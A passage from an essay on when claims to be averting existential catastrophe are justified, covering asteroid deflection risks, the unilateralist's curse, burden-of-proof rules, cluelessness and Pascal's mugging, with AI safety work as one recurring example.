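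The fullest reply is *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. It argues that asteroids are bad weapons because they destroy friends and enemies alike, cannot be used twice and are hard to hide. They also take so long to arrive that the political dispute might be over before they hit. The intended victims would have time to deflect them, which is easier than aiming them at the Earth because most paths miss it. The reply cites researchers at RAND, an American think tank, who concluded that an asteroid attack would take months at best.

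Most of these points explain why a general would not want an asteroid, but Sagan and Ostro were at least as worried about a tyrant or fanatic who wanted to kill everyone. Founders Pledge answers that such a person could find much cheaper weapons, such as a contagious disease. Deflection technology would then add to the risk only in cases where the attacker would have failed with every other weapon. This is a good reason to think the added risk is small, but it doesn't show that the added risk is below 1 in 500,000 per year. Toby Ord considers a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but still thinks it may be a bigger risk than a natural one. Founders Pledge itself expects the danger to grow if people settle other parts of the solar system, because an attacker on Mars would not have to live with the consequences on Earth.

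Nuclear explosives could also do harm even if nobody aimed an asteroid at the Earth, for instance by making nuclear war more likely. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum 2019) weighs this danger against the benefit. If other methods can handle most asteroids, nuclear explosives are needed only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare. The effect on the risk of war is harder to judge. Baum thought nuclear deflection would tend to increase the total risk, but he had low confidence in this view and expected that later work might contradict it.

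The benefit also shrinks as astronomers find more asteroids and rule out collisions. An article in Scientific American forecast that after 2020, collisions with the large objects still undiscovered would happen once every five million years, a probability of 1 in 50,000 per century. That is a tenth of the risk Sagan and Ostro started from. A defence that was worth its dangers in 1994 might therefore no longer be worth them, even if the dangers had not changed.

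### Acting on any positive net

Suppose a claimant has estimated the net effect as carefully as she can. People disagree about what she must then show, and to whom.

On the most permissive view, it is enough that an act lowers the total expected risk. If an act would lower that risk from 13% to 12%, the person should go ahead, even if the act itself has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. This view treats action and inaction alike. Someone who refuses to act avoids the 2% chance of causing a catastrophe but accepts a 3% chance of failing to prevent one.

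An act that will probably lower existential risk can still raise it on average, so asking whether the act will probably help is an easy way to misapply this view. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by two in a million. On average, the project raises the risk by 0.2 in a million.

The bigger problem is that whether someone's work removes more risk than it creates often depends on figures about which informed people disagree enormously. *Quotes*, Anthony DiGiovanni's collection of remarks about how AI safety work can backfire, includes part of a conversation about AI policy between Rob Wiblin and the researcher Helen Toner. Toner observed that having only a few AI companies would make them easier to regulate but would leave a very powerful technology in the hands of a small group. Wiblin noted that similarly informed people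 put the chance of catastrophically losing control of AI anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

Suppose that restricting AI to a few companies would halve the risk of losing control of it, but would add a one percentage point risk of permanent tyranny. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 1 in 2 will calculate that the policy lowers the total risk by 24 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000 will calculate that it raises the total by 0.95 points. Both may be reasoning correctly from their own figures, and each could sincerely believe that the other is endangering humanity. Someone who claims to be lowering the total risk should therefore check whether that would still be true on the figures of well-informed critics. They have further reason to doubt their estimate if other people could have done the same thing and chose not to.

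### Putting the burden of proof on the person who acts

A stricter rule requires people who want to intervene to prove that the intervention is safe. The best argument for this rule may be Yudkowsky's account of his own early plans, which he wrote two years before multifoliaterose criticised him for thinking himself too important.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realising in late 2002 that the AI proposals he had drawn up in 1997 would have been disastrous if they had worked at all. He had claimed to be taking into account the risk of a fundamental mistake, and had constructed careful arguments for tolerating it. He came to think that only his ignorance had made those arguments possible, since someone who doesn't know how AI can go wrong can't estimate how much harm that ignorance could do.

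He refused to say that he had almost destroyed the world, because he thought it would have been too prideful. He was right to refuse, partly because such a claim needs the same kind of evidence as a claim to have saved the world. He would have had to show that his project had a real chance of producing a powerful AI, and it probably had very little. But as he also recognised, this doesn't excuse the plan. A small chance of success reduces *S* and *D* by the same factor, so the planner is less important but the plan is no better.

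Yudkowsky concluded that the only thing that could have saved him was a rule: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He also thought AI researchers vividly feared that a rival would finish first, while the possibility that their own mistake could kill six billion people was not quite real to them. If this is common, people who try to save the world underestimate *D* more than they underestimate *S*, and their own estimate of the net effect should not be enough. His evidence was mostly his memory of himself, though few people admit this kind of mistake.

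Several commenters replied that inaction carries risk too. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought that working out how to make AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose to one that did not. Someone else answered that there was no point in building powerful AI faster without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome.

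Both replies are partly right. If a team's AI would be just as dangerous as its rival's, beating the rival removes no risk. But suppose the rival's AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and the team's own has a 20% chance. The team does not know that its AI is safe, so under Yudkowsky's rule it should stop. The rival then goes ahead, and the risk is 50% instead of 20%. The rule works well only for someone who can stop without anybody else going ahead and causing the catastrophe.

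It can also be unclear who is intervening. Petrov intervened by telling his superiors that the computer's alarm was false, although he was not certain. A rule that required proof from the person who interfered with the usual procedure would have told him to keep quiet. Putting the burden of proof on the person who acts makes sense only when there is some reason to think that things will go reasonably well if they don't. (Judges face a similar difficulty when they have to compare the harm of stopping a project with the harm of letting it continue.)

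#### Whether the field itself could backfire

Who has to be convinced is a separate question. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that research on existential risk could itself contribute to a catastrophe, and that the people who would bear the consequences should have a say in its recommendations. They call the danger that comes from responding to a threat "response risk".

Cremer and Kemp draw much of their evidence from history. Governments often use emergencies to take powers that they later keep, and human extinction would be the largest emergency. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. The same fear justified unprecedented military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp argue that these changes made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They also cite a study which found that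 more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.

Cremer and Kemp see the same danger in a proposal by Nick Bostrom, who suggested that some future inventions might be so destructive that only real-time surveillance of everyone could prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom did not want a dictatorship, but they point out that an aspiring dictator could use his argument. They would submit such policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens, and they ask researchers to consider the worst that their recommendations could lead to.

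These examples show that fear of a catastrophe can do serious damage. They don't show that the field has increased existential risk on balance, and Cremer and Kemp don't estimate the net effect. The disaster study is also weaker evidence than it looks, because governments may use more emergency provisions when a disaster is worse in ways the researchers did not measure. And a loss of democracy is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and drastic. Still, someone who claims to be saving the world by publicising a danger should consider how frightened governments will react, because their reaction is an effect of her work even though she doesn't control it.

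Here, too, the reply is that doing nothing has its own risks. Bostrom and Ord both warn against giving up technological progress, and Ord thinks that without it humanity would eventually die of natural causes, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano. Cremer and Kemp answer that they know of no convincing analysis showing that existing technology could not protect us. Their best guess is that the risk of extinction from natural hazards is between 0% and 0.05% per century. Even at 0.05%, it would take 2,000 centuries on average for a natural hazard to end the species. That leaves plenty of time to decide which technologies are safe, whereas a team with a reckless rival or an officer with a missile warning has to decide quickly.

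### A margin for acts that nobody can undo

The amount of time available is the main reason to demand a margin before an irreversible act. Suppose an irreversible project has a 60% chance of lowering existential risk by 4 in 10,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by 3.5 in 10,000. Its expected net is positive:

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.0 in 10,000

Now suppose that a few years of research would reveal whether the project is helpful or harmful, and that the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit. Waiting, and then acting only if the news is good, gives:

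0.6 × 3.6 = 2.16 in 10,000

Waiting is more than twice as good as acting immediately, although acting immediately is still better than never acting. Waiting remains the better choice unless the delay would lose more than about 58% of the benefit. If the project were easy to reverse, the person could start now and stop if it turned out to be harmful, so there would be much less reason to wait.

Sagan and Ostro gave the same kind of advice about asteroids. They supported a $300 million survey with six telescopes, which would find more than 95% of the threatening objects at least a kilometre across within thirty years. But they wanted to postpone building the means of deflection until astronomers had found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. The warning would probably come decades or even centuries in advance, and by then deflection should be cheaper and safer. They acknowledged that people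 who never developed it would eventually face an impact they couldn't prevent, but thought this would probably happen some time in the next few hundred thousand years.

Having a deflection system ready in advance helps only when the warning is long enough to launch the rockets but too short to build them. Nobody can deflect an asteroid that nobody has spotted, and if astronomers spot it fifty years ahead, there is time to build the rockets. Comets from the outer solar system may give only a few months' warning, so waiting to build a defence against them is riskier. Sagan and Ostro recognised this, but thought that such a defence was more than civilisation could afford and would bring even less acceptable dangers.

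Their advice to wait has held up fairly well. According to Founders Pledge, astronomers now track the vast majority of asteroids large enough to threaten humanity. In 2022, NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, without any nuclear explosives. Sagan and Ostro had set this method aside in 1994, partly because they doubted that such methods could move an asteroid far enough or would be available soon. (NASA did not follow their advice exactly, since it ran the test when no asteroid was on its way.)

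The right margin depends on what people could learn by waiting and how much of the danger would fall within the delay. A fixed margin, such as requiring *S* to be ten times *D*, is simpler but gives bad answers when there is no time to learn anything. If an officer has three minutes to decide, and *S* is 50% and *D* is 10%, the rule would forbid him to cut the risk by 40 percentage points.

### When the effects are too uncertain for any verdict

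All of this assumes that the claimant can estimate *S* and *D* well enough to compare them. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about the effects of our acts. Helping someone across the road might change whether they conceive a child that night, and the child's descendants might include a tyrant or a great reformer. But we have no more reason to expect one than the other, so it seems reasonable to ignore both. Greaves was more worried about cases where we have specific reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria may affect population size, which could have large effects for better or worse.

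Many attempts to reduce existential risk are of this harder kind. In *Quotes*, DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the ways AI safety work might backfire against its benefits precisely enough to say whether it helps on average "without making an arbitrary call". He adds that a calculation should allow for effects nobody has thought of. Suppose the evidence for some project supports any *S* from 1 to 3 in 10,000 and any *D* from 0.5 to 4 in 10,000. The net could then be anything from −3 to +2.5 in 10,000. Taking the middle of each range gives a slightly negative answer, but the claimant has no evidence that favors the middle.

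Karnofsky, who has spent years funding and doing such work, made a similar point about his own field in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, could do harm even though it sounds purely beneficial. A promising technique might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, give them a false sense of security, or help the wrong people control a powerful AI. He also mentioned safety researchers who do good work but annoy the wrong person.

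DiGiovanni also quotes Wei Dai's more specific argument that company leaders and policymakers won't release an AI until the safety problems they understand seem solved, but they overlook problems that are harder to understand. If so, a researcher's greatest technical success could be their most harmful act, because solving a well-understood problem may bring forward the release of an AI whose other dangers nobody has addressed.

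When Wiblin asked whether a well-chosen project might be 60% likely to help, or only 51%, Karnofsky said he tended to think it was "worse than 51/49". He was still excited about the work, but said he had to live with the possibility that his ultimate impact would be negative. Wiblin was more optimistic about effects over the next 20 to 50 years, where he thought 60% was reasonable for some projects. He added that most of the work would probably not matter either way.

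Part of this disagreement is about what counts as helping. Karnofsky considered effects on everyone who will ever live, and said that even malaria nets would be close to 50/50 by that standard. Some of his worries, such as whether future AIs might have better values than ours, are about how good the future will be, not whether humanity survives. Someone who claims only to be lowering the risk of extinction this century can leave most of them out, but the false sense of security and the earlier release of a dangerous AI still count.

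A field can also be much more reliable than the people in it. Suppose everyone in a field independently has a 51% chance of doing good, and all their effects are the same size. The chance that more people help than harm is about 73% in a field of 1,000 and about 98% in a field of 10,000. Karnofsky agreed that expanding all the kinds of AI safety work together would probably have better than 51/49 odds of doing good. However, if everyone is making the same mistake, such as bringing forward the release of a dangerous AI, adding more people doesn't help. Even when a field almost certainly reduces the risk, that is little evidence that any one member does, since that person may be among the 49% who do harm.

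If DiGiovanni is right, the uncertainty doesn't show that people should do nothing, because doing nothing also has effects that are hard to predict. Critics who say that a project is increasing the risk need to know the direction of its net effect just as much as its supporters do. People can reasonably work on a project whose net effect they can't determine, perhaps because they expect to learn more as they go, but they can't reasonably believe that they are saving the world by doing so.

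Some acts are less uncertain. If *D* is close to zero and the evidence allows an *S* anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100, the act clearly reduces risk on balance, though the size of the reduction is very unclear. The asteroid engineer might therefore have a stronger claim to be reducing existential risk if she worked on the telescopes instead of the rockets, even if her *S* were smaller. She would still have to consider who might use her list of asteroids, but anyone who wanted to use an asteroid as a weapon would also need to build the rockets.

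## What changes when others could act and have chosen not to

Suppose that ten space agencies each have a rocket that could push an asteroid off its path, and that all ten have studied the same asteroid, whose path is uncertain. Nine have had time to launch and have decided not to. The engineer works for the tenth and is convinced that it should launch. The other agencies' decisions are excellent evidence that nobody else would do it, but they are also the best reason to think that she is wrong and that the push would make a collision more likely.

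Other people's inaction therefore tends to support the uniqueness claim but also to cast doubt on the claim that the act reduces net risk. How much doubt it casts depends on why the others did nothing.

### Why the most optimistic person decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when several well-meaning people can each act alone, harmful acts happen too often. In their model, *N* people each decide whether to take an action whose true value, *V*\*, is the same whoever takes it. For existential risk, *V*\* can stand for the net risk reduction. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each person's estimate is *V*\* plus an independent random error, and anyone whose estimate is above zero acts.

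Suppose that *V*\* is −1 and that the errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person acts only if their error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. The harm is avoided only if all *N* people hold back, so the probability that at least one acts is:

1 − *F*(−*V*\*)ᴺ = 1 − 0.841ᴺ

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no greater than *x*. The formula gives 16% for one person, 58% for five and 82% for ten. So the engineer's asteroid is about five times as likely to get a harmful push if ten agencies have rockets as if only one does, even though none of the ten is careless.

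The same errors are much less likely to prevent a good act. If *V*\* is +1, all ten agencies would have to misjudge it for nothing to happen, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred million. The average of ten estimates would probably be close to the truth, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate. This is the optimizer's curse again, but with many people estimating one project instead of one person estimating many.

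Bidders at auctions face a similar problem called the winner's curse. If a dozen companies bid for an oil field, the one that most overestimates the amount of oil is likely to win and to pay too much. According to *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), the winner's curse persists in laboratory auctions despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts for a living, did no better in the laboratory than students. People who try to avert existential catastrophes get even less practice, since they rarely find out whether they were right.

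Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a harder case. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led bomb programme, because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the weapon. Bostrom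 and colleagues thought it was perhaps too soon to say whether he had been wrong to speak.

The curse also applies in reverse when any one person can block an action. If five reviewers must all approve the engineer's correction, and its true value is +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly reject it. Someone who thinks she is saving the world by vetoing a plan that everyone else supports has as much reason to doubt herself as someone who acts alone.

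### How much a refusal should count

Suppose that the engineer is 90% sure that pushing the asteroid would help. She then learns that other people with the same data have judged that it would do harm, and she thinks such people judge correctly 70% of the time. A refusal is then 30% likely if the push would help and 70% likely if it would not, so each independent refusal multiplies her odds by 3/7:

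| Independent refusals | Probability that the push would help |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 4 | 23% |

Four refusals are enough to make a very confident person think she is probably wrong, but only if the four people considered the act and judged it harmful. Most people who aren't doing a given thing have never considered it.

| Why somebody did not act | Evidence that the act is harmful | Evidence that they would not have done it later |
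|---|---|---|
| They judged it harmful | Yes | Yes, unless they change their minds |
| They lacked the means | None | Only until they get the means |
| They did not know of the danger or the idea | None | Only until they find out |
| They had nothing to gain | None | Only until somebody pays them |
| They thought somebody else was doing it | None | None |

Sorting people into these groups can greatly change the answer. Suppose twenty teams work in the field and none has done what the claimant proposes. If she counts all twenty as independent refusals, her 90% estimate falls to about 1 in 2.5 million. If she finds that eighteen had no money for it or had never thought of it, and only two examined and rejected it, her estimate falls only to 62%.

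People are also likely to interpret others' refusals in their own favour, since a claimant would much rather believe that her rivals are ignorant or underpaid than that they have seen a flaw in her plan. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, suggests asking how confident one can be that nobody has had the idea before and, if somebody has, why they did not act on it. Writing to the two or three people most likely to have considered it is probably the easiest way to find out.

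Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that some people cannot do a thing because they decided long ago that it would be a bad idea and never developed the ability. A space agency that followed Sagan and Ostro's advice not to build deflection rockets in advance has no rocket to launch, but its inaction should still count as evidence against launching one. Counting only the agencies that have rockets would leave out many of the people who thought rockets were dangerous.

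Like endorsements, refusals count for less when they depend on one another. If nine agencies all relied on one laboratory's calculation of the asteroid's path, their refusals give the engineer roughly as much evidence as one refusal would. A minority's view can even be better evidence than a majority's. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, imagined a population in which 90% take their opinion from one guru, while the other 10% follow many different teachers and all disagree with the guru.

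Others who have chosen not to act may also be planning to act later. If they plan to act in five years, acting today makes the work happen five years sooner, and *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* argues that the earlier somebody acts alone, the more likely it is that they have acted too early. Campaigners who raise an issue before the science is ready may turn politicians against it. But waiting because others are waiting makes sense only if they know something about the timing, and they may just be waiting for one another.

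### Alternatives to acting alone

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" for these situations, under which people who want to serve the common good should lower their chance of acting alone, or of blocking others alone, enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They described three ways to do this, which suit different circumstances.

The simplest remedy is for everyone who could act to share their data and reasoning. This removes mistakes that come from missing information and lets people check one another's work. If ten organisations each judge a difficult case correctly 90% of the time, the chance that none of them acts wrongly is about 35%. In *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, thorough internal and external criticism raises each organisation's accuracy to 97%, and the chance that all ten avoid the mistake rises to 74%. These accuracy figures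 are invented. But people can still disagree after sharing everything they know, and when the act is publishing a dangerous discovery, consulting widely can itself do the harm.

People who can't consult the others can discount their own estimates instead. A sensible bidder offers less than she thinks an oil field is worth, because she will win mainly when she has overestimated it. Similarly, someone who could act alone should ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had decided against it, because her decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious people should be if the true values of possible acts are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in people's estimates are equally large. A person alone should act on any estimate above zero, but two people should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four people an estimate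 above 1.

Raising the threshold in this way works well for four people. If the true value is −1, the chance that somebody acts falls from 50% to about 9%. If it is +1, somebody still acts about 94% of the time. But the right threshold depends on how many people could act and how large their errors are, and a claimant rarely knows either.

The third way is to leave the decision to somebody else, without having to change one's mind. Bostrom and colleagues summed this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because only that person's error could then lead to action, but nobody would accept such a rule. It is more realistic to follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed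 its safety. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

National laws are less useful when the effects are global, since the most optimistic government can permit what the others forbid. A vote also raises the question of who should take part. Outsiders will bear the consequences of a decision to publish a dangerous discovery, but they can't judge the decision without knowing what the discovery is. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, suggested that the few experts who know could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew too. This is better than ignoring the outsiders, but an expert who is eager to publish will probably imagine that they agree with her.

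### When everyone allows for everyone else

Harmful action becomes almost certain in a large group only if people ignore what the others' inaction implies. Suppose fifteen scientists have made the same discovery. Publishing it is equally likely to help or harm, and each scientist independently judges which with 75% accuracy. If publishing would be harmful and they all follow their own judgement, there is about a 99% chance that at least one will publish.

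A scientist who favours publishing and thinks it through will see that her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent. If they are following their own judgements, their silence means that fourteen people think publication harmful and only she disagrees, so the odds are about 1.6 million to one against her and she should stay silent too. But if all fifteen reason like this, nobody publishes, whatever their own judgement, and she learns nothing from the others' silence. Her confidence is then back to its original 75%, and she should publish.

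The way out of this circle is for each scientist who favours publishing to do so only some of the time, about 14.5% in this case. Neither choice then looks better to any of them. The results are very different from those of the simple model:

| How the fifteen decide | Someone publishes although it is harmful | Nobody publishes although it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | Almost never |
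| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| One appointed person decides | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

When scientists allow for the others' silence, they make fewer than half as many harmful mistakes. With the same accuracy, the chance of a harmful mistake would stay at about 42% however many scientists there were, instead of approaching certainty. The unilateralist's curse is therefore not inevitable whenever many people can act, as Bostrom and colleagues recognised when they discussed ideally rational agents. Still, fifteen scientists who reason this well but act separately make more mistakes than one ordinary scientist with the authority to decide, and far more than a vote would. A claimant who can talk to the others therefore has little excuse for relying on inferences from their silence.

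### What people do in experiments

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested how people behave when any one of them can make something happen for everyone. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. In some, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, while in others, members of the public played games in which they could win money. Everyone who could act had the same goal but different information about whether acting would serve it.

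Participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from acting when they should have. The tendency to act too readily was usually stronger, but fear of responsibility reduced excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

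Baldava describes one of the games in *Unilateralist*, a computer model built for a course in 2025. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. Each player gets a private clue naming one box, along with the clue's reliability, from 51% to 100%. If any player chooses box B, the group has to open it. Otherwise, the group opens box A. Players can't consult one another, so each has to decide how reliable a clue must be before acting on it.

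The model's formulas approximate the experiment's data, so the figures they give are rough. With three players and a reward of one cent, people acted on clues that were at least about 76% reliable, close to the best threshold of 75%. With fifty players, the best threshold rises to about 97%, but people's threshold rose only to about 77%. If all fifty players used a threshold of 77%, at least one would wrongly choose box B in about 94% of the rounds in which the reward was in box A, compared with about 6% if they all used 97%. Raising the reward to a dollar increased people's threshold by about four percentage points, which was more than three players needed but far less than fifty needed.

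Losing a dollar in a game is very different from possibly causing human extinction, and people may act differently in real life than they say they would in a scenario. The fear of responsibility might be much stronger when billions of lives are at stake. But people who believe that they in particular must save the world may be unusually willing to take responsibility, and the experiments did not select for such people. The results are most worrying for fields in which many people could act and nobody knows how many, because the participants seem to have paid so little attention to that number.

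### Whether conformity would have been worse

Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the historical record does not clearly support their principle of conformity, since mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed brought about much of what we now consider progress. They discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in the Vietnam War was. Most of the officials with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials, he would have kept quiet. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues admitted that their principle also seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing.

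"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers three answers to the objection that acting alone has often turned out well. People may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who did harm. Science may also have been one long bet that happened to pay off. Or past scholars may have deferred too much to authority, in which case the curse helped to offset that bias. This last answer also weakens the principle, because if people are still too deferential, removing the curse alone could make things worse.

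*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people are still too deferential. Those who defy their group risk losing friends, jobs and funding, and sometimes risk prison, so few need another reason to hold back. Its examples of valuable lone action include Petrov, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis.

These cases are less of a problem for the principle than they seem. Commenters on the post noted that the curse assumes everyone has the same goals, and that Galileo and Ellsberg arguably did not share the goals of their opponents and colleagues. Slaveholders and Nazis also had different goals from the rescuers, so their opposition to a rescue was no evidence that it would do harm. Petrov contradicted a computer, not a group of officers who had examined the same signals and disagreed with him. As with nuclear near misses,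 we can only study lone acts that humanity survived.

Another objection, made in *Against Multilateralism* (2019), is that requiring everyone's approval burdens good and bad actions alike, whereas laws, ways for people to protect themselves, and contracts that reward good results can put most of the burden on harmful ones. This argument is strong for ordinary risks but much weaker for extinction, because nobody would be left to enforce a penalty or claim compensation, and nobody can move away from the danger. Delay can still be harmful, though. If an asteroid is six months away and the agencies need eight months to reach agreement, insisting on a vote is as bad as refusing to launch.

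Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but thought that institutions often deal with the problem already, so that a lone optimist can be wrong without doing much damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because many later stages of testing are designed to catch the dangers. Markets similarly benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think worthless, since a bad idea usually ruins only the people who backed it.

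Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare but extreme disasters, for areas with little regulation, and for new technologies. He gave future AI as an example of all three. Most ways of trying to avert an existential catastrophe have at least one of these features, so people who claim to be averting one are among those least able to rely on others to catch their mistakes. If the engineer's agency launches and she has misjudged the asteroid's path, the other nine agencies can try to push the asteroid back, but only if they have kept a rocket ready and there is still time.

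## How much evidence is needed to act, as opposed to believe

Suppose the asteroid engineer has found no objection to her work among the other agencies. After subtracting any danger the work creates, she estimates that it has a one in 100,000 chance of making the difference between human survival and extinction. She has no good reason to believe she is averting a catastrophe, because she almost certainly isn't, but she may still have an excellent reason to do the work.

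About eight billion people are alive, so a one in 100,000 chance of saving them all is worth 80,000 lives on average. GiveWell estimated in January 2025 that the most cost-effective programme it had studied, which provides vitamin A supplements, saves a life for about $3,500. At that price, the $8 million that a forty-year career costs would save about 2,300 people. The engineer's work is worth 35 times as much, even without counting people not yet born.

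She needs a probability above one half to believe that her work will avert a catastrophe, but only 2,300 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1 in 3.5 million, to choose it over the vitamin programme. The second figure depends on her best alternative. If that would save only ten people, a chance of 1 in 800 million would be enough.

She can truthfully say that the danger is real, that her work has a small chance of mattering, and that this chance makes it the best use of her time. She can't say that she is saving the world or that she has saved 80,000 people, because her work will almost certainly save nobody, with a small chance of saving eight billion. If 100,000 people each have an independent chance like hers, they can say there is a 63% chance that at least one of them makes the difference, but none of them can claim those odds for herself.

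A chance of 1 in 100,000 is generous for most people. The most favourable published estimate for biosecurity implied a chance of 1 in 156 million for an average career, which is worth only 51 present lives. People who still think such a career is the best option usually count future generations. If 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years, the same chance is worth 64 million lives. But the argument then depends mostly on the number of lives at stake, which leaves it open to abuse.

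### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's mugger uses the same calculation to ask for five dollars. If his listener gives the offer a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a promise to save 10³⁰ lives is still worth ten billion lives on average. (The puzzle is called Pascal's mugging after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of eternal happiness was reason enough to live as a believer.)

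Pascal's mugger never needs evidence because he can always raise the stakes instead. People who make claims about existential risk can do the same. Bostrom has estimated that our descendants might number 10⁵², so a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing that future is worth 10²² lives. By this reasoning, if Allan Brooks's warnings about broken codes had even that much chance of securing it, they would have been a better use of his time than any ordinary charity. The same calculation would favor every claimant's project, so nobody can use it to choose between them.

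Yudkowsky did not regard serious arguments about extinction as muggings. He objected to people who hear that the stakes are enormous and conclude that the probability must be tiny. High stakes do not by themselves make a probability low. Very large asteroids hit the Earth less often than small ones because there are fewer of them, not because they would kill more people. (The leverage penalty lowers the prior that one particular person decides the fate of so many, which is a separate question from whether the danger exists.)

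A probability can also be small without being too small to estimate. The engineer can estimate the chance of an impact from craters and telescope surveys, and a new survey could change that estimate. If her estimate of her own effect is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, her work is worth between 8,000 and 800,000 lives, and even the lower figure is more than the vitamin programme's.

The mugger's listener has nothing comparable to go on. He wrote down 10⁻²⁰ to mean "extremely unlikely" and could as easily have written 10⁻⁴⁰, which would make the expected benefit of paying 10²⁰ times smaller. He also can't estimate the chance that paying would have the opposite effect, perhaps by enraging a rival magician who would then kill just as many people. Unless he has some reason to think one story is more likely than the other, he doesn't know whether paying would do good or harm.

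### Three rules for small probabilities

The simplest rule is to choose whatever has the highest expected value, however small the probabilities. One traditional defence is that people who follow this rule will almost certainly do better in the long run. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected in *Exceeding Expectations* (2019) that the standard version of this argument requires an infinite series of gambles, which nobody faces. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that people should still consider each decision as part of a larger series, because all but the most risk-averse would want to follow the rule across the whole series.

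Zhao's argument suits a doctor who makes thousands of decisions, but it gives the engineer less reassurance. Even if she had a hundred careers, each with a one in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, there would be a 99.9% chance that none of them averted it.

The main objection to maximising expected value is that it can require people to give up a guaranteed benefit for almost no chance of a larger one. Philosophers call this fanaticism, which Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defines as the view that a tiny chance of a large enough finite benefit is always better than a smaller guaranteed one, no matter how tiny the chance. Some defenders of fanaticism reply that human intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. Barrett accepts that first intuitions may be unreliable, but thinks the case against fanaticism looks stronger on reflection.

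Others accept the conclusion, as in *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, and their argument is hard to answer. Someone who is certain to save one person is offered a trade that reduces the chance of success by 1% of its current value but multiplies the number of people saved by a million. This seems a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After about 2,300 trades, the chance of saving anyone is one in ten billion. To avoid this, the person has to refuse one of the trades, even though accepting it would remove only a hundredth of the remaining chance.

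A second rule is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. Such proposals date back at least to the eighteenth century. The rule justifies ignoring the mugger, but its results depend on how finely people divide up the possibilities. Suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic impact this century, which is above the threshold. The chance for any particular month is about 1 in 120 million, so someone who considers each month separately will ignore the danger completely.

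A more careful version excludes only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability. This avoids the problem with the months, but it may not exclude the engineer's work. If the total existential risk is 12%, she lowers it to 11.999%, and neither figure is small enough to ignore. The threshold would exclude her work only if it applied to the difference between them. But then people could accept 100,000 small conveniences one after another, each adding one in 100,000 to the risk of extinction, and make extinction certain.

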